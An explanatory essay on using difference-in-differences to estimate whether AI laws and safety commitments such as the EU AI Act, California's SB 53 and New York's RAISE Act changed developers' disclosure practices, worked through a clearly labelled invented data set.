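# Difference-in-differences for judging whether an AI regulation or safety commitment changed developer behaviour

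## What the method compares and what it assumes

Difference-in-differences is a statistical method for estimating a policy's effect on the people or organisations it covers. The analyst measures how much an outcome changed among them, then subtracts how much it changed over the same period among others the policy did not cover. Baker, Callaway and colleagues (2026), in *Difference-in-Differences Designs*, trace the idea to the 1840s. They cite a count that found mentions of the method in almost a quarter of the empirical working papers published in 2018 by the National Bureau of Economic Research, an American research organisation. In their worked example, they examine whether US states lowered their death rates by expanding Medicaid, the public health insurance programme.

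Companies that build advanced AI models are a newer subject for this method and harder to study with it. The EU's AI Act has imposed duties on providers of general-purpose models since August 2025. Since January 2026, a California law, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53), has required the largest developers to publish a framework describing how they manage catastrophic risks. Twelve developers also published safety frameworks after an international AI summit in Seoul in 2024. No one ran an experiment to determine whether any of this caused developers to change what they do.

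### The trouble with before and after

Comparing developers before and after a rule can mislead, because their practices change anyway, and in both directions. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports the third round of an exercise that scores developers out of 100 on how much they disclose about their models. The average was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and about 41 in 2025. Some of that change comes from how the scoring was done, since the 2024 round let companies submit new disclosures and the 2025 round brought new indicators and new companies. Individual firms still diverged, with AI21 Labs rising from 25 in 2023 to 66 in 2025 while Meta lost 29 points between 2024 and 2025. An analyst who compared only the averages would have attributed a 21-point gain to a rule that started in the winter of 2023–24, or a fall of about 17 points to one that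 started a year later.

The underlying trend may well be downward. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, followed 710 commitments through successive versions of developers' safety frameworks and found that 75% of the traced changes weakened or removed a commitment. When Anthropic (2025) endorsed SB 53, it argued that without the law, laboratories could face growing incentives to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes in order to compete. Anthropic had taken a side in that debate, and nobody can observe what would have happened without the law. But if disclosure would otherwise have declined, a law that kept it steady would have had a real effect, and a before-and-after comparison would estimate that effect as zero.

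Comparing covered with uncovered developers after the rule has started is no better than comparing covered developers before and after it. Wan and colleagues found that companies which had signed the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI scored slightly higher in 2025 than companies which had not, but the signatories may have scored higher before they signed, too. According to Baker and colleagues, the before-and-after comparison works only if nothing besides the policy would have changed the outcome, and the after-only comparison works only if both groups would have had the same average outcome without the policy. Difference-in-differences needs neither condition, but it relies on a different one.

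### Potential outcomes and the two-by-two formula

An invented data set will serve for the calculations here and in later sections. It describes no real company. Twelve developers receive scores from 0 to 100 on a safety-disclosure checklist. A rule covers three of them, the treated developers, and leaves out the other nine, the comparison developers. Averaged over the periods before the rule (the pre-period) and after it (the post-period), the scores are:

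| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treated developers (3) | 40 | 62 | 22 |
| Comparison developers (9) | 30 | 41 | 11 |
| Gap | 10 | 21 | 11 |

The estimate is the treated group's change minus the comparison group's change, or 22 − 11 = 11 points. Subtracting the earlier gap between the group averages (treated minus comparison) from the later gap gives the same number, 21 − 10 = 11.

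The 11 points are an estimate of the average effect on the treated. Statisticians define this effect by giving every developer two potential outcomes in each period: Y(1), its score if the rule applies to it, and Y(0), its score if the rule does not. Only one of the two ever happens. In *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?*, Roth, Sant'Anna and colleagues (2022) write the effect for the period after treatment as E[Y(1) − Y(0) | D = 1], where E stands for an average and D = 1 marks the treated group. In the example, this is the average difference the rule made to the scores of the three developers it covers. The estimate does not measure what the rule would have done to the other nine.

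The average effect also depends on how units are weighted. In the Medicaid data, Baker and colleagues estimate that expansion raised deaths by 0.1 per 100,000 when every county counts equally and lowered them by 2.6 per 100,000 when counties are weighted by population. Both estimates can be correct, because the first describes the average county and the second the average adult. The checklist example counts each developer once. Weighting by users would let one large company dominate the result, which might be appropriate if the concern is the public's exposure to undisclosed risks.

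The data include the treated developers' post-period average of Y(1), which is 62, but not their post-period average of Y(0). The method estimates the missing average by adding the comparison group's change (11) to the treated developers' earlier average (40), which gives 51. The estimated effect is therefore 62 − 51 = 11.

A few lines of algebra show when that substitution goes wrong. Write T for the treated average and C for the comparison average. The estimate is

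estimate = [T(after, with rule) − T(before)] − [C(after) − C(before)]

Now subtract and add back the missing quantity, T(after, without rule), and regroup:

estimate = [T(after, with rule) − T(after, without rule)] + {[T(after, without rule) − T(before)] − [C(after) − C(before)]}

The first square bracket is the average effect on the treated. The part in braces is the bias, which is how much more the treated developers would have changed than the comparison developers if there had been no rule. *What makes a study design quasi-experimental?* (2025) gives the same derivation in reverse, from the effect to the four averages, and identifies the assumption that justifies each step.

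If the three treated developers would have gained 17 points without the rule, the bias term in braces is 17 − 11 = 6 and the true effect is 5. If they would have gained only 5, the bias is −6 and the true effect is 17. The four averages in the table are the same in both cases. Even a modest differential trend, meaning a gap that would have grown by some slope γ each half-year without the rule, can produce a bias of 6. The middle of the example's pre-period lies three half-years before the middle of its post-period, so the trend adds 3γ to the estimate, which is 6 when γ is 2 points per half-year.

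### Parallel trends

The term in braces is zero if the parallel trends assumption holds, meaning that both groups' averages would have changed by the same amount without the rule. *A formal approach to variable selection in difference-in-differences* (2026) restates this in terms of the gap between the groups, which would have stayed the same without the rule. The groups can differ in level by any amount. A developer with a large policy staff can disclose more than a small developer every year, but that difference cancels when each developer's past is subtracted. An industry-wide scare can also raise disclosure equally in both groups, but that increase cancels when the groups are compared.

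Anything other than the policy that puts the groups on different trends biases the estimate, and the way developers enter the treated group often does this. Baker and colleagues stress that parallel trends is not guaranteed by randomisation, as balance between groups is in a randomised trial. The assumption can still hold if a developer joins a voluntary pledge because it has always been forthcoming. But if it joins because it has just had an unusually bad year for disclosure and was about to recover, the estimate counts the recovery as an effect of the pledge. SB 53 raises a related worry because it exempts smaller companies, and Anthropic described the law's requirements as formalising practices that it and many other frontier developers already followed. Large developers with existing disclosure programmes may have been on a different path from exempt start-ups with none, even without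 the law.

No data can settle whether this assumption holds, because nobody can observe how the treated developers would have scored after the rule if it hadn't applied to them. *Confounding and Regression Adjustment in Difference-in-Differences* (2019) calls the assumption untestable for this reason. Analysts commonly run a pre-trend test, which checks whether the gap was already changing before treatment. A steady gap in earlier years makes it more believable that the gap would have stayed steady without the rule, but doesn't prove it. For example, competition could intensify in the same month that a rule begins and affect the covered companies most, and the earlier data would show no sign of it.

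The assumption also depends on the units of measurement. Abadie, Angrist and colleagues (2025), in *Harvesting Differences-in-Differences and Event-Study Evidence*, point out that parallel trends in the logarithm of an outcome rule out parallel trends in the outcome itself. In the example, the comparison developers' score rose by 11 points, or about 37%. An analyst who expects equal percentage growth would estimate that the treated developers would have scored 40 × 41/30, or about 54.7, without treatment, which makes the effect 7.3 points instead of 11. The analyst has to justify the choice of scale on grounds outside the data, for instance by asking whether a developer that already meets 40 checklist items finds the next ten easier or harder to meet than one that meets 30.

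### No anticipation

The algebra above assumes that the rule did not affect T(before). This assumption, called no anticipation, fails if treated developers changed their behaviour before the rule took effect because they knew it was coming.

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Anthropic released its plan for complying with the law on 19 December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025), which describes the company as the first major AI developer to publish one. A data set built from half-years would put the plan in the second half of 2025 and count it as "before" the law, so the law's most visible product would raise the baseline. It is harder to say how much of the plan's content the law caused, since Anthropic wrote that much of it reflects an evolution of practices it had followed for years.

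*Refining the Notion of No Anticipation in Difference-in-Differences Studies* (2025) shows that the estimate equals the true effect minus the anticipation effect, provided the trends would have been parallel had the treated group never planned for the policy. If the coming rule had already raised the treated developers' average by 4 points, to 40, the estimate of 11 would understate a true effect of 15.

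Early movement of this kind is likely with AI rules because they tend to come with long notice. *Studying AI Act Mentions* (Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold, 2026) gives the AI Act's timetable: entry into force in August 2024, duties for providers of general-purpose models a year later, and fines for those providers a year after that. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), a review of five years of research, reports that staff who work on responsible AI use forthcoming regulation as well as existing law to secure funding for their work. If an announcement itself changed behaviour, Baker and colleagues would date treatment from the announcement.

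### No spillover

The method uses the comparison developers' 11-point rise to estimate how much the developers subject to the rule would have changed without it. This works only if the rule did not affect the comparison developers. Igarashi (2026), in *MSE-Optimal Difference-in-Differences Estimator*, states the condition formally: one unit's outcome must not depend on which other units receive the treatment.

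Technology rules have broken this condition before. *Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance* (2022) tracked more than 110,000 websites from a year before the EU's data-protection regulation, the GDPR, took effect to six months after. Websites substantially cut their connections to outside technology providers, including websites that the regulation did not legally bind. An analyst who used those unbound websites as a comparison group would have underestimated the regulation's effect, because the method subtracts the comparison group's change. For AI developers, *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models* (2025) found that providers of language models still use the GDPR's terms in their privacy policies, and it links this to companies' wider habit of adopting EU requirements that do not formally apply to them.

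In the running example, if 4 of the comparison developers' 11 points came from copying what the rule required of their competitors, the true effect on the treated developers is 15 points. Spillover can also make the estimate too high, if comparison developers disclose less because the rule has burdened their rivals and secrecy now gives them an advantage.

The AI Act may so far have spread less than the GDPR did. In the privacy-policy study, only one provider, the French company Mistral, mentioned the Act explicitly, and it did so in a supplementary document. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues searched more than four million documentation pages on Hugging Face, the largest platform for sharing AI models, along with discussions and logs of changes, and found little more than 1,500 records that named the Act. This is weak evidence against spillover, because a developer can rewrite its documentation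 to match a law, or to match a competitor that has obeyed the law, without naming it.

### Event-study coefficients

Two averages per group conceal the path between them. The invented data in fact cover six half-years, which the examples number t = −3, −2, −1 and 0 before the rule and t = 1 and 2 after it. An event-study coefficient is the gap in one period minus the gap in a reference period, normally the last one before treatment. Here the reference is t = 0, when the gap was 9:

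| Half-year t | Gap | Coefficient (gap − 9) |
|---|---|---|
| −3 | 4 | −5 |
| −2 | 19 | +10 |
| −1 | 8 | −1 |
| 0 | 9 | 0 (reference) |
| 1 | 19 | +10 |
| 2 | 23 | +14 |

Each coefficient is a difference-in-differences that compares one period with t = 0 and, as Igarashi notes, uses no data from any other period. The coefficients after treatment show how the effect develops. Here it appears to be 10 points at first and 14 half a year later, an average of 12. The two-by-two estimate is 11 because it measures from the average gap over all four periods before treatment, which is 10, while the coefficients measure from the gap at t = 0, which is 9.

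That difference in baseline matters if developers acted early. If anticipation had raised the treated developers' average by 4 points at t = 0 but not earlier, both coefficients after treatment would be 4 points too low. The two-by-two estimate would be only 1 point too low, because it spreads the distortion over four periods. Abadie and colleagues advise analysts to choose the reference period deliberately rather than leave it to the regression software.

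If parallel trends and no anticipation both hold, the coefficients before treatment would be zero apart from noise. Abadie and colleagues read a non-zero coefficient before treatment as a sign that people reacted in advance or that the groups were already diverging. In the example, the coefficient at t = −2 is +10, as large as the first coefficient after the rule began.

Chance is a third possible explanation, and a strong one with so few developers. In this invented example, each developer's score in each period includes independent random noise with a standard deviation of 12 points, which could come from a generous marker or a document published a week late. The average of three treated developers then has a variance of 144/3 = 48, and the average of nine comparison developers has a variance of 144/9 = 16. The gap between them has a variance of 48 + 16 = 64, so its standard deviation is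 8 points. Three quarters of that variance comes from the three treated developers, so adding comparison developers would reduce it only a little. The gap of 19 at t = −2 is 9 points above the pre-period average of 10, which is only slightly more than one standard deviation. Real scores would be harder to handle in one respect, because a developer that discloses a lot in one half-year usually still does in the next, whereas the noise in this example is independent from one period to the next.

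## Choosing the treated developers, the comparison developers and the start date

Before collecting scores, an analyst has to decide which developers count as treated, which developers to compare them with, and when treatment begins. The law settles some of this but leaves more open than an analyst might expect.

### Candidate rules and their dates

Four measures are the obvious candidates. The table gives the position in early December 2026.

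| Measure | Who it covers | Steps before it applied | Application | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, duties for general-purpose models | Providers of such models on the EU market, with extra duties above 10^25 training operations | Proposal April 2021; adoption June 2024; entry into force August 2024 | 2 August 2025 | Fines possible since 2 August 2026; existing models from 2027 |
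| EU Code of Practice | Companies that sign it | Publication 10 July 2025 | From signature; 26 signatories by 1 August 2025 | No fines of its own; a way to show compliance with the Act |
| California SB 53 | Developers of models above 10^26 training operations, with the main duties only above $500 million in revenue | Introduction 7 January 2025; expansion 8 July; final vote 13 September; signature 29 September | 1 January 2026 | Penalties of up to $1 million per violation |
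| New York RAISE Act | The same two thresholds, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | First passage June 2025; signature 19 December 2025; signature of final version 27 March 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Penalties of up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations |

In the EU, a developer's duties depend on its models. According to Mojica-Hanke and colleagues, the provider of an ordinary general-purpose model must produce technical documentation, usage information for those who build on the model, a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. Providers of free open-source models without systemic risk need only the copyright policy and the summary, so a study of copyright policies would count them as treated, while a study of technical documentation could use them for comparison. Models trained with more than 10^25 operations are automatically classed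 as having systemic risk, which brings further duties, and the EU's AI Office can also assign that label itself. The AI Office can enforce the rules from 2026 for new models and from 2027 for existing ones, according to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025).

For the Code of Practice, the analyst needs a fixed list of signatories. Kroet (2025) reported for Euronews that 26 companies were among the first to sign and that Meta had said it would not. By September 2026, the European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 full signatories, plus xAI, which signed only the safety and security chapter. It is safer to define the treated group as the companies that were signatories on a stated date, because removing those that left later would make membership of the group depend on how developers behaved under the Code. The safety chapter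 concerns only the few providers of the most advanced models, so a small signatory can be treated for a transparency outcome but untreated for a safety outcome.

California's law has two tiers. *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), AGORA's copy of the statute, defines a frontier developer as one that has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations, counting later fine-tuning. A frontier developer that also had more than $500 million in revenue in the preceding calendar year must publish and follow a safety framework, and it faces the penalties. A smaller frontier developer must still publish basic facts about each new model and report critical safety incidents. The legislature found that the major developers had already voluntarily made such frameworks an industry practice. A yes-or-no measure of whether a developer has a framework would therefore have had little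 room to rise among the companies the law covers.

New York's law can't yet be used as a treatment because it has no post-period. The legislature first passed it in June 2025, according to the privacy professionals' association IAPP, and the governor signed the final version in March 2026, according to the law firm Davis Polk. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) reports that the state opened its registration portal on 10 November, and EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) describes an enforcement team announced a week later. The final text, published by the New York State Senate, requires a state office to keep a public list of the large frontier developers that have filed disclosure statements.

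Such a list would help, because outsiders often can't see how much computing power a developer has used. California's definitions may also change, since a state department must recommend any updates every year from 2027. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) write in *Trust but Verify* that California still has to decide which companies to cover as it implements SB 53.

### Four possible comparison groups

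Companies that declined to sign the Code still have to comply with the Act, as does xAI on transparency and copyright, where it must show compliance by some other adequate means. Comparing signatories with refusers therefore estimates only what signing added to the Act's effect, which could be close to zero even if the Act changed behaviour a great deal. The Code also appeared only 23 days before the Act's duties began, so in half-yearly data both start in the same period. And because companies choose whether to sign, signatories' behaviour may already have been following a different trend.

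Developers below a legal threshold have less choice about which group they belong to. A frontier developer with $400 million in revenue may closely resemble one with $600 million, but only the larger must publish a safety framework under California's SB 53. However, few developers are near the revenue threshold, and widening the range soon means comparing very large companies with start-ups. Because SB 53 uses the preceding year's revenue, a fast-growing company can also move from the comparison group to the treated group in any January, and its growth may have changed its disclosure even without the law. A company could also avoid the law by keeping its training runs under 10^26 operations, which would leave the comparison group with a disproportionate number of developers that dislike disclosure.

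Comparing one developer across two markets controls for much of what is specific to the company, because the management and often the model are the same in both. This suits outcomes that can differ by place, such as contract terms or release dates, which a later section examines for the EU. It doesn't suit published documents because, as DLA Piper's *The RAISE Act* (2025) points out, information that one state requires developers to disclose is available in all the others. A developer that has built a testing process for Europe may also find it cheaper to use the same process everywhere, which would change its behaviour in the comparison market too.

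The last option adds a comparison between practices. SB 53 requires disclosures about catastrophic risk but none about, say, the pay of the workers who label training data. If large developers were becoming more open about everything, both kinds of disclosure would rise. A triple difference takes the difference-in-differences for the regulated practice and subtracts the one for the untouched practice. Suppose that in the invented data, scores for labour disclosure rose by 9 points among the three treated developers and by 5 among the nine comparison developers. Then

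triple difference = (22 − 11) − (9 − 5) = 7

This calculation is valid even without parallel trends between the two groups, as long as any difference in trend is the same for both practices and therefore cancels. A scare about AI-designed pathogens could break that condition by pushing large developers to disclose more, but only about catastrophic risk.

The law must also have no effect on the supposedly untouched practice. A company that moves its documentation staff onto its California framework may neglect its labour reporting, and the triple difference would then add that decline to the law's estimated effect. If the law lowered the treated developers' labour disclosure by 3 points in this way, the true effect on the regulated practice would be 4 points, not the estimated 7. Subtracting a second outcome also makes the estimate noisier. If that outcome is as noisy as the first and independent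 of it, the variance doubles.

### When hardly any developer is untouched

The AI Act applies to models on the European market, wherever the developer has its headquarters, so the developers outside the Act are mostly those that don't sell in Europe. Many of them will be small or sell only in their home country, which makes them a poor comparison for a global laboratory. DLA Piper thought California's and New York's laws could together create a de facto national standard, which would leave few American developers of comparable size unaffected.

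The direction of the resulting error is easy to work out if the comparison developers copy the treated ones. Let τ be the average effect on the treated, and suppose the comparison developers pick up a share s of it by copying. If trends would otherwise have been parallel,

estimate = τ − sτ = (1 − s)τ

When s is between 0 and 1, the estimate has the right sign but is too small. In the running example, the estimate of 11 points would mean a true effect of 11 if the comparison developers picked up none of the effect, about 14.7 if they picked up a quarter of it, and 22 if they picked up half. When s is 1, the estimate is zero however much the rule changed the industry.

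The share can exceed 1 if the covered companies already did most of what a law requires, because a lagging rival that copies the new standard has more room to improve. A law that added 5 points to the treated developers' scores and 8 to those of their imitators in the comparison group would produce an estimate of −3 and appear harmful.

A finding of no effect is weak evidence that a rule failed if rivals could easily have copied it. A positive estimate is stronger evidence, because the true effect is at least as large as the estimate if the rule raised disclosure and copying is the only fault in the comparison. Igarashi points to recent methods that account for spillovers, but no method can separate the effect τ from the spillover s if every comparison developer copies to the same degree. A simple check is to rank the comparison developers by exposure, for instance by their share of European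 revenue, and see whether the least exposed changed least.

### Anticipation and the start date

A single law, such as SB 53, can have several plausible start dates. LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025), a record of the bill's progress, begins on 7 January 2025. The press release *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* announced only on 9 July that the bill would grow into a transparency requirement for the largest AI companies. Those companies had little reason to prepare safety frameworks for the bill before July, but once the governor signed it on 29 September they knew they would have to comply. In half-yearly data, the last pre-period is the second half of 2025, and all of it is suspect because companies may already have been preparing for the law.

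The EU published its Code and the Act's duties began in the same half-year, so the EU rules could have caused a change in that period as easily as California's law. The overlap continues after SB 53 takes effect, because developers spent 2026 under California's law while preparing for New York's. If nearly the same companies are treated under each set of rules, the data may support an estimate of the rules' combined effect but not of any one rule's effect.

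Anticipation is harder to avoid with the AI Act, because the Commission proposed it in April 2021, although the duties for general-purpose models entered the text later. An analyst would have to end the pre-period before ChatGPT existed to keep it free of any expectation of European regulation.

An analyst who suspects anticipation in the last pre-period can drop that period or count it as treated. In the running example, where the gaps from t = −3 to t = 2 are 4, 19, 8, 9, 19 and 23, the choice matters:

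| Treatment of t = 0 | Calculation | Estimate | Standard deviation from noise | Bias from a slope γ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep as pre-period | 21 − 10 | 11 | 6.9 | 3γ |
| Drop | 21 − 10.3 | 10.7 | 7.3 | 3.5γ |
| Count as treated | 17 − 10.3 | 6.7 | 6.5 | 3γ |

Dropping the period reduces precision only slightly here, but it moves the average "before" further from the average "after", so any differential trend biases the estimate more. Suppose that anticipation added 4 points at t = 0 and that the gap would also have grown by 2 points per half-year without the rule. Keeping the period gives errors of −1 from anticipation and +6 from the trend, or +5 in total. Dropping it removes the −1 but raises the trend error to +7, which makes the estimate less accurate because the two errors had partly cancelled. Evaluators shouldn't rely on errors cancelling, but dropping periods is safe only if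 the differential trend is small.

Counting t = 0 as treated changes what the study measures. The 6.7 points are an average over three half-years, starting when developers could see the rule coming, and the average is low because the gap hardly moved in the first half-year. This average is the right quantity if the announcement mattered, but if developers waited for enforcement, it dilutes the effect with periods in which nothing happened. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues expected developers on Hugging Face to react from 2 August 2026, when fines became possible, and extended their data to a month after that date. Since the three choices in the table give estimates from 6.7 to 11 points, the analyst should pick one before looking at the outcomes.

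### Rules that start at different times

Rules can also reach developers at different times. California, New York and Illinois have all enacted laws on frontier AI, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), and Chip Dispatch gives 2027 as the start of the Illinois law. Abadie and colleagues call a design "staggered adoption" when units start treatment at different times and then stay treated. Their example is American state laws that let one spouse divorce without the other's consent, which reforming states adopted between 1969 and 1985.

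Analysts have usually handled such data with a two-way fixed effects regression:

Y_it = μ_i + θ_t + βD_it + ε_it

Here Y_it is developer i's score in period t, μ_i is a constant for each developer, θ_t is a constant for each period, and ε_it is noise. D_it equals 1 once the rule covers the developer and 0 otherwise. If all treated developers start together and the data have no gaps, β equals the ordinary difference-in-differences estimate. With several start dates, β is a weighted average of many two-group comparisons, some of which use developers already under the rule as the comparison group.

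A small case, separate from the twelve-developer data, shows the damage. Two groups of equal size have these average scores:

| | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early group (rule from period 2) | 40 | 52 | 74 |
| Late group (rule from period 3) | 30 | 32 | 44 |

Without the rule, both groups would have gained 2 points per period. The rule added 10 points to the early group's score in period 2 and 30 points by period 3, as its staff got better at the work. It added 10 points to the late group's score in period 3. For this layout, the regression formula reduces to

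β = ½[(52 − 40) − (32 − 30)] + ½[(44 − 32) − (74 − 52)] = ½(10) + ½(−10) = 0

The comparison that gives 10 is sound because the late group was still untreated in period 2. The comparison that gives −10 subtracts the early group's gain in period 3 from the late group's gain in the same period. Of the early group's 22 points, 20 came from the rule's growing effect, but the regression treats them as background trend. The regression estimate is therefore zero, even though the rule raised scores by 10 to 30 points. If the effect on the early group had stayed at 10, both comparisons would have given 10 and the regression would have been right.

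Igarashi lists Goodman-Bacon (2021) and Callaway and Sant'Anna (2021) among the papers that deal with this problem. Callaway and Sant'Anna's solution is to sort developers into groups by start date, g, and to estimate a separate effect for each group in each period:

ATT(g, t) = average change in group g from period g − 1 to period t, minus the average change over the same periods among developers still untreated in period t

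In the small example, the early group's effect in period 2 is (52 − 40) − (32 − 30) = 10. Neither group's effect in period 3 can be estimated, because the rule covers everyone by then. If the example also includes a group that the rule never covers, with scores of 20, 22 and 24, the early group's estimated effect in period 3 is (74 − 40) − (24 − 20) = 30, and the late group's is (44 − 32) − (24 − 22) = 10. Both estimates are correct. The analyst averages the separate effects only at the end, using openly chosen weights, such as the number of developers in each group.

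When developers have different start dates, an event-study coefficient from the usual regression can include effects from other periods, so a pre-treatment coefficient can differ from zero even when trends are parallel. Sun and Abraham (2021) avoid this by estimating a separate series of coefficients for each group of developers that shares a start date. Each group is compared with never-treated developers or, if there are none, with the last group to start. The method then averages the series, weighting each group by its share of the treated developers.

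After working through two applications, Abadie and colleagues judge that uneven effects are unlikely to be a serious problem for such studies in practice. Their divorce data still show that a single coefficient can hide how an effect changes over time. The two-way regression gives a small fall of 0.22 divorces per 1,000 people, not clearly different from zero, while the event study shows a rise of about 0.3 in the first seven years and a later fall to about 0.4 below the level without reform.

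Their reassurance may not carry over to AI developers, because some states in their data never reformed. California and New York now use the same two thresholds. Even before they did, DLA Piper found it unclear whether any developer would fall under one law and not the other. So the state laws add start dates without adding a group of developers that starts late. Groups that start at different times are more likely to come from companies passing $500 million in revenue in different years.

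### A checklist for when no valid comparison exists

If the answer to any of these questions is no, the analyst should ask a narrower question, such as what effect signing the Code had beyond that of the Act, or describe the changes without claiming that the rule caused them.

- Can the analyst name several developers that have no duty under the rule for the outcome in question? A smaller frontier developer in California fails this test for incident reports but passes it for safety frameworks.
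- Did those developers have little reason to copy the treated ones, or do they at least differ in how much reason they had?
- Do the data include periods before developers could see the rule coming?
- Was this the only rule to start, or to come into view, for the treated developers in those periods? If not, the estimate belongs to the package.
- Did developers end up in their groups for reasons unrelated to where their disclosure was already heading?
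- If the rule started at different times, does every group still have untreated developers to compare with in each period the study reports?
- For a triple difference, would the rule have left the untouched practice alone, including through the staff and money it took away?

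## Turning model releases into a panel of outcomes

Difference-in-differences requires a panel, which is a table with one row per developer per period and an outcome in each row. The invented data have 12 × 6 = 72 rows, and none is missing an outcome. Real developers release models when the models are ready, sometimes three in a month and then none for most of a year. The analyst has to turn those releases into rows, and careless choices at this stage can create a spurious effect or hide a real one.

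### From releases to rows

The analyst must first decide what counts as one release. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) combined more than 100,000 test results on 5,816 models and had to reconcile labels such as gpt-4, gpt-4-0613 and OpenAI GPT-4, which different sources use for the same model. Counting each label as a release would give that model three times its proper weight. Size variants and previews raise the same problem, and a preview in June with a final version in July would also put the model in two half-year periods.

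Even a careful count of model releases leaves many gaps in a quarterly panel. In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) scored the reports that accompanied 186 model releases since 2018. They rated the detail on seven subjects, including bias and environmental cost, from 0 (nothing) to 3 (enough to understand the evaluation). Nine of the 30 quarters in the data have no scored release, even with all developers pooled. The average score fell from 1.64 in the last quarter of 2021 to 0 in the next and then rose to 1.0, but those averages are based on two models, one model and five models respectively.

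There are three common ways to reduce releases to one value per period. They differ in how much noise they leave and how much serial correlation (similarity between a developer's errors in consecutive periods) they add.

| Method | Noise | Serial correlation | Periods with no release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average all releases | Falls with the number of releases, so it differs between rows | Adds little | Stay empty |
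| Keep the flagship only | That of a single release in every filled row | Adds little, unless one flagship serves for two periods | Stay empty |
| Carry the last value forward | That of a single release, repeated | High, because neighbouring rows share the same error | Filled with old values |

Averaging scores across a developer's models can mislead when the mix of models changes. If a developer releases a flagship that scores 60, and six months later releases another flagship that scores 60 and two small models that score 30 each, its average drops to 40 even though it documents its main product as well as before. Scoring only the flagship avoids this, but the analyst then has to decide which model is the flagship. OpenAI published no system card (its usual safety report) for GPT-4.1 in 2025 because, it said, the model was not a frontier model. An analyst who accepts such labels lets the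 developer decide which releases count. A fixed rule, such as choosing the most expensive general-purpose model on sale, is safer.

Carrying values forward can erase part of the effect. Suppose a rule adds 12 points to the next report from each of three treated developers, but one releases nothing in the first half-year afterwards. Its old score is used for that period, so the average effect appears to be 8. Carrying a value forward also repeats its error, which makes the data look more precise than they are. If the noise is independent across periods and has a standard deviation of 12 points, a developer's average over two periods has a standard deviation of 12/√2, or about 8.5. If the second value is a copy of the first, it is still 12.

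Carrying the last value forward is correct for a document that stays in force until the developer replaces it, such as a safety framework or a usage policy. For reports tied to a release, leaving the row empty or using longer periods is better, though longer periods reduce an already small number of periods. If rows stay empty, the analyst should subtract each developer's own earlier average before averaging across developers. Otherwise the group average moves whenever a developer that usually scores high or low is missing from a period.

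### Why thirty releases from three developers are three treated units

If each of the three treated developers releases ten models in a half-year, the analyst has 30 scores, and standard regression software will treat them as 30 independent observations by default. They aren't independent, because the same staff at each developer probably write all ten of its reports from the same template.

Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, found this pattern in the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face. The safety vocabulary in the documentation varied by developer, and the texts clustered by developer. A model's popularity explained less than 1% of the variation in how fully its documentation covered governance. Keywords measure quality only crudely, but they are good evidence that a developer has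 a house style.

To see what this does to precision, split the noise variance of 144 in the invented data into 108 that all of a developer's releases in a half-year share and 36 that belongs to each release alone. The standard deviation of the treated group's average is then:

- with one release per developer, √(144/3) = 6.9 points
- with ten releases per developer, √[(108 + 36/10)/3] = 6.1 points
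- with 30 releases wrongly treated as independent, √(144/30) = 2.2 points

The 27 extra releases reduce the noise by less than a point, and adding more could not bring it below √(108/3) = 6. In this example, the 30 releases carry as much information as about four independent ones.

The same principle applies to companies. If a treated developer hires a new head of policy in the month the regulation takes effect, all ten of its reports may improve, and having ten reports instead of one doesn't help the analyst separate the effect of the hire from the effect of the regulation.

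### Outcomes that can be scored back in time

An outcome is usable only if it can be measured both before and after the rule, so it has to come from dated public records. Four outcomes usually meet this requirement.

The simplest outcome is the number of safety tests a developer reports at release. An analyst can apply one scoring guide to reports from every period, preferably with the dates hidden from the scorers. Counting tests is more reliable than comparing their results. *Evaluation Cards* found that 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs had results from only one party. Where several organisations had reported on the same measure, their results differed by more than the study's 5% threshold about half the time.

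When a report names an outside evaluator, the analyst can also check the claim of outside testing against what the evaluator published. In 2025, five of the 13 companies that Wan and colleagues scored named the outside parties they had contracted to evaluate risks. A developer that names nobody may still have used outside testers.

The number of days between a model's release and its safety report depends on which two dates the analyst picks. Fortune (2025) reported in April that Google had released a preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, the usual summary of a model's tests and limits. Google later published a six-page card and, according to Fortune, promised a fuller technical report when the final version became generally available. The card was late if the analyst counts from the preview, but early if the analyst counts from the final version.

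Some reports never appear, or haven't appeared when the study ends. Dropping those releases would remove the longest waits. A yes-or-no outcome, such as whether a report appeared within 30 days, keeps those releases in the data, provided every release is at least 30 days old when the study ends.

An analyst can measure release delay, the time between a model's launch in one market and its launch in another, from announcements and archived availability pages. Outcomes can also come from old versions of standing policies, as in Zhu's corpus of safety frameworks, and from the published evidence that researchers have scored against the White House's voluntary commitments.

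Much of what a regulator would most like to know leaves no such trace. Outsiders can't reconstruct how many hours a company spent testing a model in 2023, which tests it ran and never published, or which releases it cancelled. A survey can't recover this information either, because it can't establish what a company would have been willing to reveal three years ago. Anyone can still measure some behaviour of old models by running new tests on those with public weights, but developers often withdraw closed models.

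### Disclosure and conduct

All these outcomes except release delay and new tests of old models pass through what a developer chooses to publish. For a count of tests,

tests reported = tests run × share reported

Suppose a developer runs 20 safety tests and reports 8 of them. A reporting rule then leads it to report 12. A score that counts reported tests rises by half, although the developer still runs 20. The developer might instead drop tests whose results it would dislike publishing, run 15, and report 12. The score again rises by half, but the rule has reduced testing by a quarter.

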